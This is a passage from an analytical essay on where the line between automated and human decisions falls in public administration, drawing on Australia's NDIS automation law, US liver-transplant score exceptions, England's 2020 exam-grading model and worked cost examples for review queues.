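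In the NDIS's *a new way of planning*, the agency promises that trained staff will always approve plans and that participants can still go to the tribunal. Both promises are compatible with the briefing, since staff could approve a budget they can't change and the tribunal could order another assessment. The government has moved the start of the new planning from mid-2026 to April 2027. It still plans to consult on updated rules, which could let staff adjust a budget.

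### The power to automate discretion

In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to control the scheme's costs. Proposed section 59B(4) would let the agency's chief executive arrange for computers to take actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. According to the Parliamentary Library, the bill applied the automation powers to paying or rejecting claims and to approving plans under the existing system. The minister could add other decisions later, and the government mentioned the new planning system as a possibility in its explanatory memorandum.

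By 2024 Australia had 46 provisions that let computers make decisions under particular statutes, but Brennan and colleagues knew of none that expressly covered discretionary decisions. They wanted parliament to ban automating such decisions unless automation clearly benefits the person affected. They note that the memorandum's examples of automated actions all involved rejecting claims.

Their claim that even sophisticated AI can rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance was easier to defend a few years ago, but their objections to the bill's safeguards don't depend on it. Only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and they could not delegate this power to staff. Nothing obliged them to consider a request. If one participant in a thousand asked each year, the chief executive would receive about 770 requests, or three every working day. Reserving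 this power for the chief executive also seemed to limit internal review, because the chief executive can't review their own decisions.

The bill's proposed section 59D(3) would confine the automation of evaluative decisions to their objective parts. But the chief executive would write the procedure for applying this limit, and parliament couldn't veto it. Brennan and colleagues wanted the statute itself to spell out which parts a computer may handle.

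The section seems to have passed largely as drafted. In July the House of Representatives made one change to the automation provisions, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). It requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists many Senate amendments, on subjects from kickbacks to debt recovery, but none on automation. abilityNEWS reports that the Greens and independents still considered the automation powers too broad, which also suggests that the Senate hadn't narrowed them.

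The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, after a deal between the major parties, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). Less than seven weeks earlier, the Senate had voted to restore the human override in aged care. The NDIS bill became law on 20 August.

In its summary of the new law, the NDIS (2026) promises that people will continue to make decisions that are complex, discretionary or require judgment, "such as on plans". This describes current policy, but the agency doesn't present it as a legal duty, and a later chief executive could change it.

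From February 2027, an expiring plan will also renew automatically with the same supports, less any cuts that apply. A participant whose circumstances have changed significantly can ask for a reassessment, but has to notice the problem and make the request. Under a Senate amendment, a request that the agency leaves undecided for 90 days counts as refused, so the participant can seek a review.

### A general law for Australia

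The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider one legal framework for automation across all its services. The Attorney-General's Department began a consultation in late 2024, but Brennan and colleagues found that it had published no conclusions by May 2026. The iTnews article *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a move towards regulation led by the Attorney-General.

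Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit automating discretionary judgments, with exceptions. Agencies would have to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and a person would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also set up a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. It would give Australia something like the German test and a version of the European one, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

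### Rewriting a judgment as a formula

Chaney's bill would share a weakness with section 35a, because both protect discretion only where the legislature has left some. Suppose a statute entitles a disabled person to "the help they reasonably need". Deciding what is reasonable takes judgment, so an official has to do it. Parliament then replaces those words with £400 a week, less £90 if another adult lives in the household. The decision now has only one lawful outcome, so a computer may make it. A disabled man whose wife is too ill to help him would lose the £90 and the right to have an official decide his case, yet the new arrangement would still satisfy the discretion test.

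Governments have good administrative reasons to rewrite laws this way. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to draft new laws so that agencies can administer them digitally, using objective criteria where possible. Australia changed its disability law in 2024 so that the agency must calculate a participant's new budget by applying a method in the rules to the assessment report. If that method fixes the amount, the agency can keep its promise about discretionary decisions even though no official has any say over the budget.

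Italian courts have responded by examining the formula itself. As Stefano D'Ancona recounts in Zußner and Wang, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in 2019 that an algorithm must meet the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as any other administrative rule. A court in Naples added in 2022 that officials exercise their discretion when they choose the algorithm's parameters, so the legal safeguards should apply at that stage. This kind of review can remove a bad formula for everyone, but it does little for a person whose circumstances a reasonable formula doesn't account for.

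Defenders of formulas reasonably reply that when parliament puts the £90 deduction in a statute, members can debate it in public, newspapers can report it and voters can punish the people who chose it. The deduction also applies equally to claimants, however well they argue. An official's private habits seldom get the same scrutiny. The Dutch officials who once gave women smaller study grants would have found that practice much harder to defend if it had been a clause in a bill.

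Applying the formula equally can still be unfair, because it treats a man with a healthy wife and a man with a seriously ill one alike. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allows the legislature to generalise in mass schemes only if the resulting hardships would be difficult to avoid, affect relatively few people and are not very severe. Rare cases can easily meet the first two conditions, but losing £90 of care a week might well be too severe to meet the third.

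The strength of the reply also depends on who writes the formula. It is strongest when parliament itself enacts the deduction. It is weaker for Australia's disability budgets, where a minister makes the rules that set the calculation method. It is weaker still for the aged-care tool, because the Aged Care Rules leave out part of the calculation, and members of parliament could hardly debate equations the government hadn't shown them.

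## Who should set the boundary, and how should it move?

An unpublished boundary is as hard to debate as an unpublished formula. The boundary may be only a threshold in the software or a sentence in a staff manual, but moving it changes who gets a hearing, how long people wait and how much money remains for routine awards. Setting it is partly a spending decision, and different people would make it differently.

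| Who could set the boundary | What they know | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The purpose of the payment and the total budget | Public approval, and somebody else to blame for hard cases |
| Agency | Patterns across many claims, appeals and costs | To stay within budget and avoid complaints |
| Software team | Which facts the system holds and how well the detector works | A test that is easy to program and rarely changes |
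| Caseworker | The claimant and the local circumstances | To help the claimant, or to clear the day's files |
| Applicant | Facts that nobody has recorded | A larger award |

The people who know most about a case tend to have the strongest interest in its result, so it makes sense to divide the job of setting the boundary. The legislature can decide the purpose of the payment, the budget and which decisions always need a person. The agency can set and publish the test for sending other cases to a person, using its software team's measurements of what the detector misses. Caseworkers and applicants can request review of cases the test missed, as long as someone else decides the award, though some of these reviews will be unnecessary.

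### Exceptions to a liver score

The best figures on how exceptions to a scoring rule work in practice come from medicine. In the United States, the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) largely decides which patients are first offered a liver from a dead donor. It runs from 6 to 40 and uses blood tests to estimate how urgently someone needs a transplant. It works badly for some patients. For example, a person with liver cancer may have good blood results while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help.

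Hospitals can therefore request a higher score for a patient. *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board* (Prentice, 2017) describes the process at the time. For many recognised diagnoses, an exception set the score at 22 and raised it every three months by an amount representing a 10% rise in the risk of dying on the waiting list. Regional boards judged the requests that needed review, and most regions had their own criteria.

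Exceptions spread quickly. Massie, Caffo and colleagues (2011), in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes*, studied 88,981 adult patients and found that the share with a liver-cancer exception rose from 10.5% to 15.5% between 2002 and 2008, while the share with an exception for another condition rose from 7.0% to 13.5%. In the study's later years, the odds of dying while waiting were less than half as high for patients with exceptions as for other patients with the same priority. If the extra points had matched the extra danger, the two groups would have faced similar risks. Deaths on the list are an incomplete test for cancer patients, though, because part of the aim is to operate before the tumour spreads.

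A patient's chances of getting an exception also depended on the region. In the year to June 2015, regions approved between 75.8% and 93.5% of requests, and the share of transplant recipients with an exception score ranged from 29% to 61%. *Fair is fair* cites a study of about 79,000 patients in which the regions where livers were least scarce had the largest share of patients with exception points.

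Exceptions outside the standard diagnoses bear most directly on discretion, because reviewers had to judge each one. Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality*, found that these exceptions raised patients' average score from 11.9 to 23.9. Yet among patients with the same blood results, each extra point was associated with a slightly lower risk of death. The blood-test score identified which of two patients was at greater risk about 89% of the time, compared with 86% once the exceptions were included. On average, then, the reviewers' discretion made the ranking a little worse. *Regional Variation in Appropriateness of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma Model for End-Stage Liver Disease* (2020) was more favorable, finding exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer appropriate nationally but too generous in many regions.

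### What the national board changed

In May 2019 a national board replaced the regional ones. A computer now approves a request if the patient meets the written criteria for a diagnosis and the hospital accepts the standard score. Other requests go to specialists in adult liver cancer, other adult conditions or children's cases. Under the 2017 proposal, five randomly chosen reviewers consider each request and four must agree. If its request is refused, the hospital can appeal to the same five reviewers, then to a panel of nine and finally to the national liver committee.

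The board also ended the automatic rises. The proposal gave most adults with a standard exception three points less than the median score at which people nearby had recently received transplants, up to a limit of 34. If that median was 28, the exception score was 25. Because exception scores depend on the scores other patients need, they can't overtake those scores merely because time has passed. Some doctors had blamed the old rises for raising the score everyone needed. *Is Percentage Exception at Transplant a Driver of MELD Inflation?* (Schladt, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the share of exceptions didn't seem to be the cause.

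Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, compared two-year periods before and after the reform.

| Measure | May 2017 to May 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| First requests approved by computer | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Renewals approved by computer | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| Average time to a decision | 5.7 days | 4.1 days |
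| Adult transplants without an exception | 68.3% | 82.0% |
| Transplants per 100 years of waiting, no exception | 49 | 71 |
| Transplants per 100 years of waiting, liver-cancer exception | 70 | 57 |

Patients without exceptions fared better in the second period, while those with liver cancer fared worse. These changes can't all be attributed to the board, because the second period began with new rules on how far livers could travel and fell almost entirely during the pandemic.

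Regional differences persisted. Before the reform, the share of transplants that went to patients with exceptions ranged from 26% to 40% across regions, and afterwards it ranged from 15% to 25%. Every region's share fell, but the highest went from about 1.5 times the lowest to about 1.7 times. Even if a national board judges requests consistently, hospitals may differ in how often they send them, and regions may also have different patients.

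After the reform, people whose first request had been refused died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 20.1 per 100 years of waiting, up from 10.0. Foutz treats the change as statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but that isn't a reliable test. A direct comparison of the rates suggests that chance would produce such a large gap only about 1% of the time. The pandemic may explain some of the increase. The board was also refusing more people, who may have been sicker than those the regions had turned down. The new rate is close to the 18.4 for patients without exceptions, so it isn't clear that the board was refusing people in unusual danger.

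### From livers to money

A fixed budget is like a fixed supply of livers, because an exception for one person leaves less for the others. Under an open-ended entitlement, taxpayers pay for the exception instead. Similar regional differences probably arise in public budgeting, since local benefit offices can develop their own habits, as regional boards did.

Ahn's finding about accuracy applies less well to care budgets. The MELD score predicts one outcome, death, from blood tests closely related to it, so reviewers have little to add. A care-budget formula omits far more of what matters. Researchers can also use hospital death records to check whether an exception matched the patient's risk of dying, but no similar record shows what a disabled person's budget should have been.

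An agency can pay first and correct the amount later, but a heart transplant can't be reversed. Status exceptions for heart patients take effect before regional boards review them. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* found that more than a quarter of patients with exception requests received a heart before the board had received the paperwork. Boards later refused the requests of 115 people who had already received transplants ahead of more than 7,000 other potential recipients. An agency could recover a provisional payment from someone whose request failed, although demanding money that the person has already spent on care also does harm.

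### Class size and school grades

England's 2020 school grades show how a boundary can favour one group without anyone intending it. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to achieve and ranked the students in each subject. At A level, which most students take at 18, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to the exam regulator Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

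To prevent this, Ofqual used a statistical model to predict the spread of grades in each subject at each school from the school's past results and the current students' earlier attainment. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade.

Such predictions are unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual drew a boundary by class size. If n students took the subject this year and m appear in the school's past data, the size is

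H = 2nm / (n + m)

Students kept their teachers' grades when H was below 5 and received the model's grades when it was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. For example, 6 students this year and 12 in the past data give H = 8, so the teachers' grades count for 70%. If the teachers put half the class at grade A or above and the model predicted 20%, the blended figure is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41%, before rounding to whole students.

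The gradual change avoided treating a class of 14 very differently from one of 16. Ofqual also tested different thresholds on the 2019 results, assuming that teachers would grade 30% of students one grade too high. Thresholds of 1 and 10 raised the share of A-level grades at A or above by 0.43 percentage points, 5 and 15 by 0.89, and 10 and 20 by 1.51. Setting the thresholds was therefore partly a decision about how many extra top grades to give, and to whom.

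Small classes are more common in fee-paying independent schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in those schools, 2.0 in comprehensives and 0.3 in the colleges that teach many older teenagers. In Latin, where many classes are tiny, results at A or above exceeded the statistical prediction by 19.7 points, compared with 0.4 in mathematics. FFT Education Datalab's *A-Level results 2020* (2020) attributed the independent schools' success to their small classes. In Channel 4 FactCheck's *Did England exam system favour private schools*, Ofqual said its arrangements were the fairest possible. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for exempting small classes, but the exemption left students in large classes at a relative disadvantage.

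*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model gave 39% of entries a lower grade than the teacher had. Four days after the results came out, Ofqual gave every student the higher of the two grades, which raised at least one grade for 68% of candidates.

Independent schools still had an advantage after the boundary was removed. The Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* puts the final rise in A* grades at about 11 percentage points in independent schools, 6 in state-funded schools and 4 in colleges. Independent schools have more students near the top grade, so equally generous teachers would produce more A* grades there. Class size therefore explains only part of the difference.

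It was also a poor test for novel cases. In a later report on unusual students, described in FE News' *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), Ofqual acknowledged that the model could be unreliable for students whose earlier results differed greatly from their schoolmates'. A brilliant student in a class of thirty at a school with poor past results needed individual attention, but the boundary left that student to the model.

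### Ten officers for the work of sixteen

In the earlier example, an imperfect detector referred 8,250 of an agency's 100,000 cases to officials. Suppose the referred cases arrive over a year and each takes three hours to review, for a total of 24,750 hours. If each official works 1,500 hours a year, the agency needs 16.5 officials.

If it hires only ten, they have 15,000 hours and can review 5,000 cases. The other 3,250 join a queue. By the end of the first year, a new case waits about eight months for a decision, and by the end of the second about sixteen. The table compares several ways the agency could respond, using the same invented losses as before.

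| Response | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 16.5 officers | Officials review all 8,250 cases | 18.4 |
| Let the queue grow | Officials eventually review each case | 18.4, plus the harm from delay |
| Raise the referral threshold | Officials review the 5,000 most suspicious cases | 20.9 |
| Choose cases by lot | Officials review 5,000 of the 8,250 at random | 22.4 |
| Shorten each review to 1 hour 49 minutes | Officials review all 8,250 cases quickly | 18.4 if they stay as accurate |

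The figure for the higher threshold assumes that the 5,000 cases include 2,500 novel ones, half of the total. The higher threshold does better than a lottery because the cases the detector flags most strongly are more likely to be novel. Rushed reviews would do better still if officials remained accurate, but worse than the higher threshold if the officials' average loss rose from 52 to more than about 82.

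Hiring the 6.5 missing officers looks like good value in this example. At an invented cost of £50,000 each, they would cost £325,000 a year and let the agency catch 1,000 more novel cases than it could with the higher threshold. That is £325 per case, compared with the rule's typical error of £20,000 on each of those cases.

An agency may still not hire them, because it pays their salaries while claimants bear most of the consequences of errors. It also has a reason to raise the threshold instead of letting the queue grow. Newspapers can report a queue of 3,250 people, but the 1,000 people excluded by a higher threshold are less visible because they just receive the computer's decision. Raising the threshold quietly would be harder if the agency had to publish each change with an estimate of how many novel cases it would miss.

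### Paying for the exceptions

Raising awards also costs money. Suppose the agency's budget is £1 billion and officials raise the awards in the 3,500 novel cases they catch by an average of £4,000, again an invented figure. The increases total £14 million, or 1.4% of the budget.

The agency could reserve £10 million for exceptions. This would protect routine awards, but if cases arrived steadily, the fund would run out after about 37 weeks, and somebody whose wife fell ill in week 40 would get nothing extra. Releasing the money monthly would spread the shortage over the year without ending it. The agency could instead cap each increase, as the liver policy caps most adult exception scores at 34. A cap would make spending more predictable but reduce increases most for the people with the greatest unusual needs.

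The remaining choice is to cut routine awards by an average of £140 to cover the whole £14 million. Losing £140 may be easier to bear than going without £4,000 of necessary care, but the cut affects nearly everyone, including people whose awards were already tight. Planning for this in the original budget would probably be fairest, so no one receives a sudden cut. If spending then exceeded the plan, the legislature could add money or openly lower the routine rate.

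Ofqual faced a similar choice in 2020. It could have lowered grades in larger classes to offset the generous grades in smaller ones, which would have kept national results close to the prediction. It let national results rise instead, because students in large classes would otherwise have received worse grades than the evidence justified. Ofqual could do this because higher grades required no extra money, but an agency with a fixed budget can't let its total spending rise.

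### Too many requests or too few

Finance ministries tend to fear that every exception will encourage more requests, and the early growth of liver-transplant exceptions gives that fear some support. But few people use some other ways of challenging a decision. In Australia's aged-care system, fewer than one assessment in 200 led to a request for review. In Michigan, people appealed about 7% of the fraud findings.

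Much of the difference probably depends on who has to ask. Liver patients have hospital staff who know the criteria, handle requests regularly and want their patients to get a transplant. Hospitals sent about 10,000 first requests in the two years after February 2020. An older Australian who needs home care, or an NHS patient with a busy doctor, may have nobody to make a request for them. The same agency can therefore receive too many requests from well-represented people and too few from everyone else.

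Even professionals may avoid an option that looks risky. From February 2016, American liver transplant programmes could override a review board's refusal and list a patient at the score they wanted. The liver committee then reviewed whether the override was justified and could refer the hospital to the committee that enforces professional standards. When the liver committee proposed abolishing the power in 2017, Prentice reported that only one programme had ever used it intentionally. The committee also considered the override confusing, and hospitals had another way to list very urgent patients. Those are fair reasons to abolish it, but low use is weak evidence that nobody needed the power, because any programme that used it faced a review.

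An agency can let every claimant write to a person without giving every claimant a full review. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 claimants write a message in a free-text field. Full reviews of all 10,000 cases would take 20 officers. A first reading that spends five minutes on each message and passes on only those that might matter would take about 833 hours, a little over half an officer's year. The agency would still need to check a sample of the messages it set aside, because a hurried reader can miss an unusual fact too.

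It should also compare how often different groups request exceptions. Massie and colleagues found that the share of patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer ranged from zero to 13.1% across the areas served by organ-procurement organisations. Chance explains some of that spread in small areas, but a region that sends no requests may have patients whose cases nobody is raising.

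### Turning exceptions into rules

If officials keep making the same exception for the same reason, the agency can add that exception to the rule. To notice the pattern, it needs officials to record the relevant fact, the amount they changed and why. A short list of reason codes makes similar cases easy to count, while a sentence of free text records facts that no code covers.

Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of rules gives a rough idea of when to add a provision to the algorithm. If a new provision costs £60,000 to draft, program and test, and each three-hour review costs £120, the provision pays for itself after 500 cases. Rarer exceptions are usually better left to officials, unless the delay from review does serious harm.

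American liver policy has followed this path for years. The committee periodically examines exception requests for conditions that reviewers should treat alike. It then issues guidance, as it did for polycystic liver disease and certain tumours, or writes criteria into the policy. Once the criteria are precise enough, a computer can apply them. By December 2025, patients with any of nine diagnoses could receive automatic approval if they met the criteria, according to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026).

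The committee also had to correct rules it had already made. Patients with liver cancer received standard exception points from 2002, and *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* cites studies suggesting that this gave them too much priority. In October 2015 a revision made them wait six months before their extra points took effect and capped their score at 34. The national board's reforms later replaced the automatic rises in score, and from September 2020 the computer could renew any liver-cancer exception that met the standard criteria.

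Critics can fairly object that an agency that turns every exception into a rule ends up with a longer rule that is still rigid. The liver-cancer points were such a rule, and correcting them took thirteen years. Longer rules also create new gaps, because ten yes-or-no exceptions can combine in 1,024 ways and the drafters will have considered few of them. Copying officials' habits can make matters worse if the habits are bad. A committee that had written the average non-standard liver exception into policy would have preserved the excess priority that Ahn and colleagues found.

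The objection is much weaker if people still review the cases the new provision doesn't fit. Between July 2022 and July 2024, the liver board considered 4,179 first requests for liver cancer that the computer had not approved, and it granted 84% of them. The refused patients tended to have more aggressive cancers. Scott Biggins, the liver committee's chair and one of the researchers, told UPMC this was evidence that automation hadn't gone too far. This difference does show that reviewers distinguished between patients, but the study didn't test whether the computer's approvals were right. The 84% approval rate may also mean that the written criteria are still too narrow.

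Expiry dates help keep both awards and rules up to date. A liver exception lapses unless the hospital renews it every 90 days. The disabled man's extra £90 a week could last for the six months of his wife's treatment, with a reminder before it ended. But renewals can fail for reasons unrelated to need. Under the old liver system, one late renewal sent all of a patient's later renewals to the full regional board, even when the patient still met the criteria. This added an estimated 800 reviews a year.

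A provision that began as an exception could also expire after, say, three years unless the agency showed from recent cases that it still worked. Otherwise, an official should go back to deciding the affected claimants' cases, because the original formula had already worked badly for them.
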